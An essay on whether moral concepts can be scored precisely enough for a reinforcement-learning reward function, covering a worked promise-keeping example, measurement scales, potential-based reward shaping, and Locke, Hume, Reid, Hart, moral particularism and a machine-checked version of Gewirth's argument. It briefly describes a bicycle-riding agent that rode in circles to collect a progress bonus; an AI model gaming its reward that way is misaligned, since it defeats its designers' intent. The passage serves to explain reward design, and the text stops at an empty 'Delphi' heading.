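# Can moral concepts be made exact enough for a reward function? Definition, degrees of value and comparison between persons

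## What a reward function requires of a moral concept

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation a machine can be in, or to each action it can take there. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system acts step by step, receives a number after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. Games are easy to score this way, since a win can count as 1 and a loss as 0. Moral concepts such as promise, theft or gratitude have no ready-made scores, so a designer who wants a machine to respect them through its rewards has to assign the numbers.

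Philosophers asked whether moral concepts can be that exact long before machine learning. In the seventeenth century, John Locke claimed that people can know the essences of moral terms perfectly. In the eighteenth, Thomas Reid argued that affections have no measurable ratios, and economists have since debated whether anyone can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Reward functions are a convenient place to start because their mathematics determines what "exact enough" must mean.

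### A promise as a decision problem

Suppose an office software assistant has promised Ana a report by noon. At mid-morning Ben asks it for help with something else, and it has time for only one of the two jobs.

Researchers model cases like this as Markov decision processes. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes their parts. A state includes everything that affects what can happen next. Here, the promise is open, it is ten o'clock and Ben is waiting. An action is something the assistant can do in a state, such as writing the report or helping Ben. A transition is the move from one state to the next after an action, and it may depend partly on chance. Suppose a report begun now has a 90% chance of being ready by noon, because the data might arrive late, while helping Ben makes it certain that the promise will be broken. A reward function assigns rewards to states, actions or transitions.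 Suppose the assistant receives 6 immediately if it helps Ben. At noon, it receives 10 if Ana has her report and −5 if she does not.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Murphy notes that this assumption is not restrictive in principle, since a designer can always enlarge the state until it holds the entire past. The designer has to include the past when the reward depends on keeping promises, because whether an email sent at noon keeps a promise or is only a courtesy depends on whether the assistant promised that morning to send it.

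The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole course of events. Later rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that determines what the assistant does in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. If noon is one step away and γ is 0.9, the two policies compare as follows.

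- Write the report: 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5)) = 7.65
- Help Ben: 6 + 0.9 × (−5) = 1.5

So under the optimal policy the assistant keeps the promise, or at least tries to. With γ at 0.3, the same rewards give 2.55 for the report and 4.5 for Ben. The optimal policy changes when γ is about 0.44. Murphy describes the discount factor as the designer's choice, just like the reward function, and here that choice alone determines whether the assistant keeps its promise.

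Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a moral theory has already slipped in with this machinery. On her account a system that maximises reward reasons as a hedonistic act utilitarian, that is, as someone who holds that the right act is whichever one produces the most pleasure. This seems half right. Nothing ties reward to pleasure: the designer above attached it to a promise, and could have left Ben's convenience out of the sum altogether. The maximising is real, though, and it puts a price on the breach. Raise the reward for helping Ben from 6 to 13 and his side wins, 8.5 to 7.65. (Whether every goal fits the form of a summed reward, as the so-called reward hypothesis has it, is a further question.)

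### Four demands

The designer made four kinds of decision in choosing 6, 10 and −5, and a moral concept could support some of them but not others.

First, the concept must either apply or not apply in each state, because a reward function returns a number for every state. Ana may get her report at five past twelve, or at noon with a chapter missing, or she may have said in the corridor that tomorrow would do, and the function must still return a number. Giving the awkward cases 0 is still a judgement, because 0 is better than −5 and worse than 10. An intermediate score is too, since 2.5 is as exact a claim as 10. Even a plain goal can be hard to recognise. In Murphy's example from the video game Minecraft, a single state may not reveal whether an agent has managed to "shear the sheep to obtain wool", so the MineDojo simulator's researchers trained a model to score a run of recent video frames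 against the goal. For a promise, the relevant run may be months long, and much of it may have taken place where the machine could not observe it.

The cases also need an order. Most people would rank a late report above no report, but how a late report with an apology compares with a punctual, careless one is less clear. A reward function gives each case a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. The function therefore ranks every pair, including pairs for which the concept doesn't determine an order.

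A reward function must also assign sizes to the differences between cases. Keeping faith with Ana rather than breaking it raised the reward from −5 to 10, a difference of 15, which is exactly two and a half times the gain of 6 from helping Ben. Ordinary moral speech rarely makes distinctions finer than "worse" and "much worse".

Lastly, the goods of different people must be measured on the same scale. If the designer had measured Ben's benefit in a unit one third as large, the same help would count as 18, and helping him would score 13.5 against 7.65 for writing the report, although Ben would be no better off. Roff notes that a utilitarian also has to decide whether to count everyone's interests alike or to give friends and fellow citizens extra weight. That decision presupposes a common scale, because "double weight for Ana" has no definite meaning unless Ana's units and Ben's are the same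 size.

### Three kinds of scale, and why order is not enough

Measurement theory gives "having a size" a precise sense. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes lengths in inches and centimetres as equally legitimate. The psychologist S. S. Stevens used this fact to classify scales by which relabellings turn one legitimate set of numbers into another.

Any relabelling of an ordinal scale that preserves the order records the same facts. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* gives the example of mineral hardness, where three minerals numbered 1, 2 and 3 could equally be numbered 1, 50 and 51. An interval scale allows only positive affine transformations, which multiply by a positive number and add a constant. Celsius temperature is the usual example. The steps from 10 to 20 degrees and from 20 to 30 are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and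 86. But 20 degrees is not "twice as hot" as 10, because 68 is not twice 50. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvin, has a fixed zero and allows only multiplication by a positive number, so "twice as much" makes sense.

Suppose the concept of a promise gives only a ranking of outcomes. Breaking the promise is worst, keeping it with a plain report is better, and keeping it with an excellent report is best. At half past eleven the plain report is ready. The assistant can send it or keep working, with an even chance of an excellent report by noon and an even chance of no report.

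If the outcomes are numbered 0, 1 and 1.5, going on has an expected value of 0.75, so the assistant should send the plain report, which is worth 1 for certain. If they are numbered 0, 1 and 10, going on has an expected value of 5, so the assistant should go on instead. Both sets of numbers keep the outcomes in the same order and are consistent with everything the concept supplied.

The choice depends on whether the excellent report lies more than twice as far above the breach as the plain one does. An interval scale preserves this ratio of differences without needing a fixed zero. Multiplying 0, 1 and 1.5 by 3 and adding 7, for instance, gives 7, 10 and 11.5; going on is then worth 9.25, and sending the report, at 10, is still better. An ordinal scale is not enough because an expected return is an average, and Stevens's classification, as *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces it, allows the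 median for ordinal scales but the arithmetic mean only from interval scales upward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, likewise conclude that when machines learn a reward function from comparisons, data that give only the order of outcomes are not enough to find an optimal policy where chance affects the outcome.

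Even in a world without chance, an order of single steps would not be enough, because adding up value over time requires sizes, just as gambling does. Leaving discounting aside, two plain reports on successive days come to 2. One excellent report and one broken promise come to 1.5 on the first numbering and 10 on the other, so the numberings disagree about which pair is better. An order would be enough if it ranked whole courses of events, since the assistant could then take the one at the top.

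### Which changes to the rewards leave the best policy alone

A concept need not determine every digit of a reward function, because some changes to the numbers make no difference to what the machine should do. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number multiplies all expected returns by it, and the best policy stays best. Adding the same constant to every return shifts them all together, with the same result. Returns, then, need an interval scale. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching result from the other direction: preferences between lotteries over whole courses of events, if they obey the expected utility axioms, fix the returns up to a positive affine transformation. (Rewards for transitions that can never occur remain free.)

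These permissions cover only changes to the whole reward function. Changing one person's share of it, such as by tripling Ben's numbers alone, could reverse the decision about Ana's report.

Adding a constant to every step's reward, unlike adding one to every return, can change which policy is optimal. Suppose an assistant can either deliver at once, which ends the episode with a reward of 5, or make excuses to the client for ten steps, for a total reward of 0. Without discounting, delivery is better by 5 to 0. If a designer who prefers positive numbers adds 1 to each step, delivery earns 6 for its single step and the excuses earn 10, so the optimal policy changes from prompt delivery to delay. If both courses ran for the same number of steps, they would gain equally and the optimal policy would stay the same. Designers sometimes use this effect on purpose. In the shortest-path problems that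 Murphy describes, a reward of −1 for every step short of the goal makes shorter routes better. So where episodes can end at different times, a reward of 0 for a step means that the step is exactly as good as having finished already.

A more surprising harmless change comes from the practice of reward shaping. A reward that arrives only at noon gives a learning system little to go on in the morning, so designers add bonuses for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that leaves the optimal policy intact. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward R for going from state s to state s′ by action a with

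R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches and takes away the potential of the state it leaves. Over a course of T steps everything in between cancels, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes what remains as

G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0),

where G is the old return and G′ the new one. The starting state s_0 does not depend on the policy. The term for the final state shrinks to nothing in an endless course, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. For courses that do end, Skalse and colleagues set the potential of terminal states to zero, which removes the term there too. Every policy that starts in s_0 therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s_0), and their ranking stands.

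Suppose a half-written report has a potential of 2 and an unwritten one has a potential of 0. With γ at 0.9, writing the first half earns a bonus of 1.8. Deleting it on the next step brings a penalty of 2, which discounting reduces to 1.8, so the assistant gains nothing by writing and deleting repeatedly. A flat bonus of 2 for every new half-report, with no penalty for deletion, would reward endless rewriting. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes a similar failure in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which a bicycle-riding agent, rewarded for progress, rode in circles collecting the bonus instead of heading for its goal. He also stresses that the guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed during training.

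Potentials also explain the trouble with constants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats adding a constant to every reward as a special case of potential shaping, which is correct when Φ has the same value in every state and γ is below 1. But a terminal state must have potential zero, so once episodes can end, a nonzero Φ can no longer be the same everywhere, and results like 6 against 10 become possible.

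Ng and colleagues also show that any change other than positive scaling and potential shaping may make a worse policy come out best, unless one assumes something further about the environment. This exception matters a good deal for moral concepts. In Ana's case, with γ at 0.9, the assistant should write the report as long as the reward for a broken promise is below about 2.6, so −5 and −500 lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices if the same function also guides the earlier decision whether to promise anything. With one chance in ten of failure, a promise the assistant honestly tries to keep is worth 8.5 if the penalty is −5 and −41 if it is −500 (again without discounting). If not promising is worth 0, an assistant with the harsher penalty should never promise. How exact the numbers must be therefore depends on how many different situations one function has to cover.

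The next two sections discuss whether moral terms apply exactly, in Locke's theory and in attempts to write such terms as rules, logic or learned judgement. The sections from Hutcheson's moral arithmetic to the values that do not fit easily on a single scale cover order and the size of differences, and the two after those cover the common scale between persons. The last two before the conclusion apply all four demands to machines. They discuss which moral orderings a summed reward can express and what rewards learned from human choices measure.

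## Locke's claim that moral terms have exactly knowable essences

John Locke thought that vagueness about justice or murder was inexcusable, because people form these ideas by combining others and can in principle list everything they put in. They could not do the same for gold, whose inner make-up nobody in his day knew. He concluded that people could prove moral truths from definitions, much as geometers prove theorems. If he was right, moral terms can meet the first of the four demands, a definite answer in every case, better than most other words can. His argument, in Books III and IV of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (1690; online edition 2004), has five steps.

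1. Moral ideas, such as theft and gratitude, are mixed modes: ideas that the mind puts together itself rather than copying from things.
2. An idea that copies nothing has no hidden nature behind it. Its real essence (what makes the thing the kind of thing it is) is therefore the same as its nominal essence (the idea that people attach to the name).
3. So people can know the real essence of a moral kind perfectly, by listing the parts of the idea.
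4. To demonstrate something is to see, through a chain of intermediate ideas, that two ideas agree or disagree.
5. Since people can know moral ideas perfectly, they can demonstrate moral truths as they demonstrate mathematical ones.

### Gold and murder

Locke explained the second step by a contrast with gold. People use the word for a body that is yellow, heavy, malleable, fusible and "fixed", meaning that fire does not drive it off. That list is only the nominal essence. The real essence is the arrangement of tiny parts that produces those qualities, and he compared people's ignorance of it to that of a countryman gazing at the great clock of Strasbourg, who sees the hand move and hears the hour strike but knows nothing of the wheels. Someone who knows only that a lump is yellow, heavy and fusible cannot work out whether it is malleable. They have to hit it with a hammer. (Chemists have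 since found out what gold is made of, but they did it by experiment, so the contrast with murder survives.)

Locke points out that, in nature, the idea of killing is no more closely connected to the idea of a man than to the idea of a sheep, yet people made killing a man a separate kind, murder, and did not do the same for killing a sheep. They also made killing one's father a separate kind, parricide, but not killing one's son. English speakers treat a wound that begins with the point of a weapon as a separate kind, stabbing, while speakers of other languages do not. Locke calls these combinations arbitrary, a word that then mainly meant "dependent on human choice" and did not suggest that the choice was random, as Jonathan Bennett explains in the notes to his modernised text, Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (2004). People separated parricide from other killings because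 they thought it more heinous and wanted to punish it differently. They can even form such an idea before anyone has committed the act, as legislators do when they forbid something new. So a person cannot find out whether their idea of adultery is correct by examining actual cases.

Changing the definition of a moral term changes what the term refers to. If a lawyer removes malice from the definition of murder, the result describes a different crime, manslaughter, because the word "murder" refers only to what its definition specifies. Chemists who add "dissolves in aqua regia" to their idea of gold, by contrast, think they have learned more about the same substance.

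But moral rules are also about human beings, who have hidden constitutions as gold does. Locke replied that in morality "man" means only a bodily, rational creature. A monkey that could reason with general ideas would therefore be subject to the moral law, whatever its shape, and naturalists may still argue about whether a particular infant is a man in the physical sense. This keeps the idea exact, but people who disagree about how to treat a creature often also disagree about whether it can reason.

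### Two moral theorems

Locke gives two examples and claims he can be as certain of them as of anything in Euclid. One is "Where there is no property there is no injustice." Its proof is short because he defines property as a right to anything, and injustice as the violation of that right.

- Suppose that someone commits an injustice.
- By the definition of injustice, that person violates somebody's right to something.
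- By the definition of property, a right to something is property, so there is property.
- Hence where there is no property, nobody commits an injustice.

Apart from the definitions, the proof needs only the assumption that nobody can violate a right that does not exist. It needs no premise about who owns what, or even about whether injustice is bad. Whether the theorem is plausible depends on what "anything" includes. If it includes people's safety and good name, then assault and slander are injustices and the theorem is unobjectionable, though "property" then covers far more than goods and land. If it includes only goods and land, the theorem implies something few people would accept, that where no one owns anything, nobody can do an injustice to others even by beating or slandering them.

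The other example is "No government allows absolute liberty." Here a government is the establishment of society on rules that require conformity, and absolute liberty is the freedom of anyone to do whatever he pleases. Suppose some government allowed absolute liberty. As a government, it would require conformity to at least one law. Anyone who wanted to break that law would not be free to do so, yet under absolute liberty he would be, which is a contradiction. The added assumption is that a government cannot both require something and leave people free not to do it. The theorem is not about how much liberty a government ought to allow, and an anarchist could accept it and give it as a reason for having no government.

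### Why ethics looks less certain than geometry

If moral truths are as certain as Locke claimed, people should disagree about them less than they do. Locke attributed the disagreement partly to the lack of diagrams. A circle drawn on paper stays the same while geometers reason about it, and they can recheck the proof as often as they like. Moralists have only words, and although a written word also stays the same, the idea it stands for may change in one person's mind and usually differs between people.

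Moral ideas also have more parts than the figures of ordinary geometry. A geometer who tried to prove something about a heptagon but left out one angle would be reasoning about the wrong figure. Locke thought people made the same mistake with moral words all the time, keeping the name while dropping or adding a part of the idea. Long arguments also overload the memory. People can add up a long column of numbers because they write the numbers down, but moralists have no such notation.

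Locke's remedy was for writers to define each moral term by listing the ideas it stands for, and then to keep to that list. He thought this would remove a good part of the difficulty, and he left open whether someone might one day find something like algebra to deal with the rest. He was less hopeful about curing self-interest, because he observed that people who want esteem, riches or power adopt fashionable opinions and look for arguments afterwards.

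The remedy is demanding. Locke notes that someone who defines justice as treating people and their goods according to law does not have a clear idea of justice until they have a clear idea of law. The analysis has to continue until it reaches simple ideas, which come from experience and which no definition can convey. Locke tried this with murder in Book II of the *Essay*. His list includes willing, planning beforehand and malice, which he explains as wishing ill to another. But a hired killer may wish his victim no ill. John Colman argues in his doctoral thesis, *The Moral Epistemology of John Locke* (Colman, 1973), that every such list must end with "other things being equal". Similar doubts appear in the modern debate about whether anyone can codify morality.

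### The treatise that Locke did not write

Locke's friends wanted more than two theorems. William Molyneux, an Irish scientist, asked him for a treatise on morals. In 1692 Locke answered cautiously that he thought he had seen that morality could be demonstrated, but whether he could do it himself was another question, since not everyone could have demonstrated what Newton had. Molyneux kept asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke’s Moral Philosophy* quotes Molyneux's letters of September and December 1693, and by 1696 he was calling the missing work a "book of offices", or duties.

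This time Locke replied that he had not quite given up the idea and sometimes put materials aside for it. But he doubted it was wise to begin at his age and in his health, and added that the Gospel already contained so perfect a body of ethics that reason might be excused from the inquiry. Catharine Trotter Cockburn, a philosopher who defended the *Essay* in print, made another appeal to him in 1702, but he died two years later without writing the work.

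Locke does not take back the claim, which he had called a conjecture, in his reply. His failure to write the book is weak evidence against the claim, since he was old and ill. The two theorems are better evidence, and his critics attacked them early.

### Berkeley, Hume and Reid

The philosopher George Berkeley wrote in his early notebooks that anyone who wanted to demonstrate morality would apparently only need to compile a dictionary and check whether one term's meaning contains another's. He also remarked that Locke's two examples were trifling by Locke's own rule. Locke had called a proposition trifling when it merely repeats part of a definition. "Lead is a metal" is trifling because anyone who knows what lead is already knows it. "Injustice involves property" seems to be trifling in the same way.

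Colman replies that the dictionary was only the later part of the plan. Locke first meant to show that human beings have duties at all, by reasoning from the ideas of a wise and powerful creator and of rational creatures who depend on him. This also answers critics who complain that no definition can oblige anyone to do anything, because Locke agreed with them. In "Of Ethics in General", which he left unpublished, he wrote that a moralist who defines the virtues without showing a lawgiver's command behind them teaches people only how to speak properly. But Colman's reply defends Locke's plan, not his examples, and Colman himself finds it difficult to see how Locke could have defended those against Berkeley.

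Geometry offers a better defence of Locke's method than his own examples do. It also begins with definitions, yet Pythagoras's theorem is not trifling. Locke pointed out that someone could study the axioms indefinitely without discovering the theorem, because that requires finding the intermediate ideas that connect the triangle with the squares on its sides. Perhaps moral ideas have similar connections that nobody has yet traced.

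David Hume gave a reason to doubt that exact definitions would let us demonstrate moral truths as we do mathematical ones. In the last section of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he limited demonstration to quantity and number. Quantities consist of similar parts, so they can be equal or unequal in complicated ways that take work to trace. Other ideas are simply different from one another, and he thought reasoning could do little more than note the difference. He argued that nobody can learn the Pythagorean theorem from exact definitions alone, but anyone can see that there is no injustice without property once injustice is defined as a violation of property. He called this proposition about injustice a more imperfect definition.

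Hume is right about the example, but his limit looks too strict. Suppose that promising someone a horse transfers the right to it at once, and that people can promise only what they have a right to. A man who has promised his horse to one neighbour then cannot validly promise it to another, because the first promise took away the right he would need for the second. Neither rule implies this by itself, and the argument requires no measurement. Lawyers draw much longer chains of consequences from their rules. So there can be moral theorems that are not obvious from any one definition. But they are no more certain than the rules they start from, and many people would reject the first rule here, saying that a promise creates only a duty to hand the horse over later.

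In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Thomas Reid objected that Locke's argument covers only things the mind makes by putting ideas together, and persons are not made that way. The argument therefore does not apply to what Reid considered properly moral propositions, those about whether a particular person has an obligation. In his view, what a person ought to do depends on the constitution God gave them and the circumstances in which he placed them, and no one can demonstrate such contingent facts. Reid thought that people recognise the first principles of morals through conscience, and reason from there.

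Locke could have granted most of this. He held that moral truths, like those about circles, do not depend on whether anything in the world fits them. He wrote that Cicero's book on duties is just as true even though nobody lives up to it, and that if murder deserves death "in idea", so does any actual deed that fits the idea. Observation has to establish that a deed fits. A judge with a perfect definition of murder, for example, still has to find out what the accused intended. He and Reid may disagree mostly about which propositions to call moral, but Reid's are the ones a person needs when deciding what to do.

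### When two people define justice differently

The argument so far assumes that people agree on definitions, but Locke also considered what would happen if they did not. His example is a man who forms the idea of taking from others, without their consent, what they have earned by honest work, and calls it "justice". Locke replied that the wrong name changes neither the thing nor the reasoning about it, just as calling a right-angled triangle a trapezium does not change its properties. He admitted that wrong names usually cause more disorder in morals than in geometry, where drawing the figure can clear up the confusion. But listeners who look past the word to the idea will find that everything true of injustice is true of it.

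This deals with a man who uses an odd name for a familiar idea, but not with two people who have different ideas, each a reasonable candidate for the name. Locke describes a dispute of that form in physics. Descartes defined body as nothing but extension, so he could prove that there is no empty space, since any space is extended and is therefore body. Someone who defines body as extension together with solidity can prove just as rigorously that there may be empty space. Locke accepts both proofs but concludes that neither establishes what exists, for which people have to rely on their senses.

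Suppose a village in a drought has one spring, on land that nobody owns, and a strong man occupies it and keeps the others away. One villager defines injustice as the violation of property and proves that the man has committed none. Another defines it as keeping from people what they need to live when one has more than enough, and proves that the man has committed it. Neither villager has made a mistake, and they do not contradict each other, because they are talking about different ideas. But the village still has to decide whether to drive the man off. The villagers cannot settle that by examining the spring more closely, whereas Locke's physicists could appeal to their senses.

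Henry Lee, one of Locke's first critics, objected in a passage Colman quotes that if everyone makes their own ideas of virtue and vice, nobody else can judge whether those ideas are right, and so nobody can be refuted. Locke had two partial answers. He told writers to keep as near as they could to common usage, because language belongs to everyone, though he also complained that common usage leaves "justice" loose and undetermined. He also said that where God or another lawmaker has defined a moral name, it is not safe to use it in any other way. People can therefore learn from a dictionary or a statute book how those around them use a moral word, but they can't learn whether that usage is right unless the lawmaker cannot be wrong.

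Locke believed that God was such a lawmaker and had laid down a natural law that reason can discover. Colman reports that in "Of Ethics in General" Locke contrasts the standards that a country happens to teach with rules "not made by us, but for us". Colman takes him to mean that people's moral ideas are right only if they match these rules. The rules supply a standard, but they undermine the second step of the argument. If the right idea of justice has to match something that people did not make, then justice is more like gold than Locke said, because a person could list every part of their idea of it correctly and still have the wrong idea.

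Recent scholars disagree about how much this matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Forde (2011) holds that Locke's demonstration needs a divine lawgiver to ground morality at all, while Stephen Darwall (2023) holds that people need God's rewards and punishments to have enough reason to obey. Both points concern why anyone should follow the law and don't help the villagers find out which definition agrees with it. Locke's early *Essays on the Law of Nature* is the most promising source for the law's content. There he infers duties from human nature, arguing that because people have an impulse to preserve themselves and an inclination to live in society, God must intend them to do both. But that argument begins from observation rather than from definitions, and both villagers could claim that their idea of injustice serves self-preservation and society.

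Other scholars conclude that Locke promised less than he seemed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patrick Connolly (2019) thinks that Locke's claims for demonstration were modest and that he cared most about the effort to understand one's duties. Tim Stuart-Buttle (2019) thinks that Locke expected reason to miss some duties and relied on revelation to supply them, which agrees with what he told Molyneux about the Gospel. Elliot Rossiter (2022) finds him committed both to mind-independent moral facts and to a morality that the mind constructs, a tension that Locke's writings leave unresolved. On any of these readings, natural law can give Locke a standard for correct definitions, but it cannot give him mathematical certainty that he has met it.

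Fixing a definition is still useful. If two magistrates agree on the facts and agree that theft is taking what belongs to another without consent, they must reach the same verdict, and either can show when the other is being inconsistent. But they can't determine from the definition whether a starving man who takes a loaf has done wrong. If they add an exception for starvation, then on Locke's view they have made a new idea, which they can know as exactly as the old one, so they need a reason other than exactness to choose between the two.

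## Writing moral terms as rules, logic or learned judgement

Locke's two magistrates could at least agree on a definition of theft. Many later philosophers doubted that anyone can write a correct definition for every moral word. A designer could tolerate this up to a point, because people can apply a boundary reliably without being able to state it exactly. Most English speakers can hear that "him went home" is ungrammatical, though few can state the rule. A reward function needs a number for each case, and a judge who gets the cases right could supply it without a definition.

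### Moore's question and Waismann's cat

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "good" cannot be defined. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be the same as asking whether pleasant things are pleasant, and nobody who understood the words could wonder about the answer. But people do wonder whether pleasant things are good, and Moore thought the same would be true of any other property used to define "good".

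This test is too strict. Chemists once understood the word "water" but still wondered whether water was H₂O, which it is. In the same way, all good things, and only good things, may share some property even if "good" does not mean that property. That would satisfy a designer, but the designer could not establish it from the meanings of words. The designer would have to check the property against cases that somebody had already judged.

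Friedrich Waismann raised a different problem in *Verifiability* (1945), about words much plainer than "good". The word "cat" causes no trouble in daily use, but no definition of it covers everything that could happen, such as a cat growing to a gigantic size or coming back to life after dying. Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. People can cure vagueness with a more precise rule, but every new rule has an open texture of its own.

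The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars are plainly vehicles, but the people who wrote the rule never thought about a child's electric toy car, so they never decided how much quiet they would give up for a child's fun. Hart concluded that an official faced with the toy car has to make that choice, because the meaning of "vehicle" does not settle it. Defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor would remove the choice, but it would also ban electric wheelchairs. Hart objected that such definitions decide future cases before anyone knows what those cases will involve.

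Open texture therefore doesn't prevent exactness. If Ana says in the corridor that tomorrow would do, the assistant's reward function will still return a number for noon. The difficulty is getting that number right in a case nobody anticipated.

### Is there a pattern to find?

John McDowell doubted that even the settled cases of a moral concept need have anything in common that an outsider could recognise. Even if we described every action that people correctly call pious, he argued, there might be no way to say without moral words why just these actions belong together. Someone who had only the descriptions could not apply the concept to new cases. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives the example of a grown man who dances in colourful costume before his aged parents. Chinese onlookers see filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such dances and notice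 everything they share, yet have no idea why they count as filial piety.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that there must be a pattern. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000; online edition 2024), they show how moral verdicts depend on the facts. Breaking a promise seems wrong until we learn that it saved a life, and seems wrong again when we learn that it led to many more deaths. In one of their arguments, as Tsu presents it, people learn a concept from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones, which would be a mystery if the examples shared nothing that a learner could pick up. The pattern may be complicated. Wittgenstein said that games have only overlapping similarities, but every game could still have at least one feature from some list, and Jackson and his colleagues count that as a pattern too. The argument they treat as decisive is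 that words apply to things because of what those things are like. If right actions had nothing in common except being right, they say, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" so consistently to those actions and to no others.

Tsu answers that nobody has produced the list for games. He also offers other explanations of how people learn. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins as birds, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones instead of checking for a common feature. As for consistency, Tsu points out that people consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry.

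These replies count against a pattern that someone could write down, but less against patterns in general. For example, a machine could compute how closely a bird resembles a typical robin from the bird's natural features. The two sides may want different things from a pattern. Most of them accept that two actions cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so in principle there is a table that matches complete descriptions to verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), both sides refuse to call such a table a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. A reward function does not have to explain anything, but it has to be small enough to build, and the table's existence does not guarantee that.

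### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, holds that moral thought does not depend on principles. His main argument is that the same fact can count as a different reason in different contexts. For example, the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, as at a funeral, or no reason at all.

Pekka Väyrynen, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept that reasons may change in this way but argue that this does not rule out principles, because the changes may themselves follow rules. On one reading, Kant thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an action only when the moral law permits that happiness and the means to it. The significance of happiness then varies from case to case according to a principle. Dancy replies that such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Whether they are accidents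 depends on whether anything deeper explains them, which cannot be settled just by showing that reasons change.

If Dancy is right about reasons, a designer should not attach a fixed penalty to every lie and a fixed bonus to every joke and add them up. A function that takes in the whole situation avoids this problem, because it can let one feature cancel another. A more serious problem for reward functions is the claim, which Selim Berker attributes to particularists, that no finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. If so, no program could get every case right, because every program is finite. Berker objects that particularists who say this can no longer explain what it means for a reason to count in favour of something. McKeever and Ridge add that people who judge well in unfamiliar situations must be relying on a limited number of considerations that interact in regular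 ways. Their critics answer that people know plenty in other fields without principles, and that even wise people may fail when a situation is completely new.

Some philosophers have looked for a compromise. Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if an action is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong in normal conditions, which do not include a game of bluff. Both proposals fit what people believe about lying, but neither gives a machine enough to apply it. The machine would also need all the other principles to check Holton's clause, and moral judgement to recognise normal conditions. Locke's list for murder has the same gap if, as Colman argued, it must end with "other things being equal".

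### Gewirth's argument in a proof assistant

A designer can get rid of such clauses by writing the theory in formal logic, as computer scientists have done with an argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he first set it out in *Reason and Morality* (1978). In outline, it runs:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
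2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, meaning that others ought not to interfere.
6. Every agent can reason in this way, so every agent has the right.

In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded the argument for Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program that uses the rules of a logic to check that every step of a proof follows from the definitions and axioms. Isabelle/HOL verified the whole proof in under a second on a standard laptop. A companion program found a small imaginary world in which all the axioms are true, which shows that they do not contradict one another. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*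 (2018), their first version, proved only that each agent must claim the right for itself. The 2019 version added the proof that each agent must grant the right to all the others.

Step 5 is the hardest to accept, because needing something does not obviously give anyone a right to it. The commented code, *Theory GewirthArgument*, contains three premises that close the gap, none of which Gewirth had listed:

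- If something is possible, and is good for an agent as a matter of definition, then on that condition it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
- Somebody interferes with a thing exactly when that thing is not possible.

So my freedom and well-being ought to exist. They therefore ought to be possible, so nobody ought to interfere with them, and by the definition of a right, I have a right to them. Benzmüller and his co-authors call the problems that the software found in Gewirth's argument minor in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019). The repairs may be minor as logic, but most of what Gewirth's critics dispute is in the first added premise, which goes from what an agent values to what ought to be. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as the weakest premise they could find that makes the argument work. The third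 added premise is also odd if taken literally, because it implies that somebody is interfering whenever a person cannot possibly be well, even if the cause is an incurable disease.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have let Gewirth's critics name the exact line they reject, which is an improvement over arguing about the prose. Neither of them claims that Gewirth was right.

The theory is exact, but its proof does not help anyone recognise a violation. In the code, "freedom and well-being" is an undefined symbol, constrained only by axioms that agents need it for every purpose, can have it and can lack it. Having air to breathe seems to meet all three conditions, and the proof would still hold if the symbol meant that. András Kornai proposed in 2014 that Gewirth's principle could keep a very capable machine from violating human rights, but the machine would still need another way to determine whether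 locking a particular door takes away a particular person's freedom.

### Delphi

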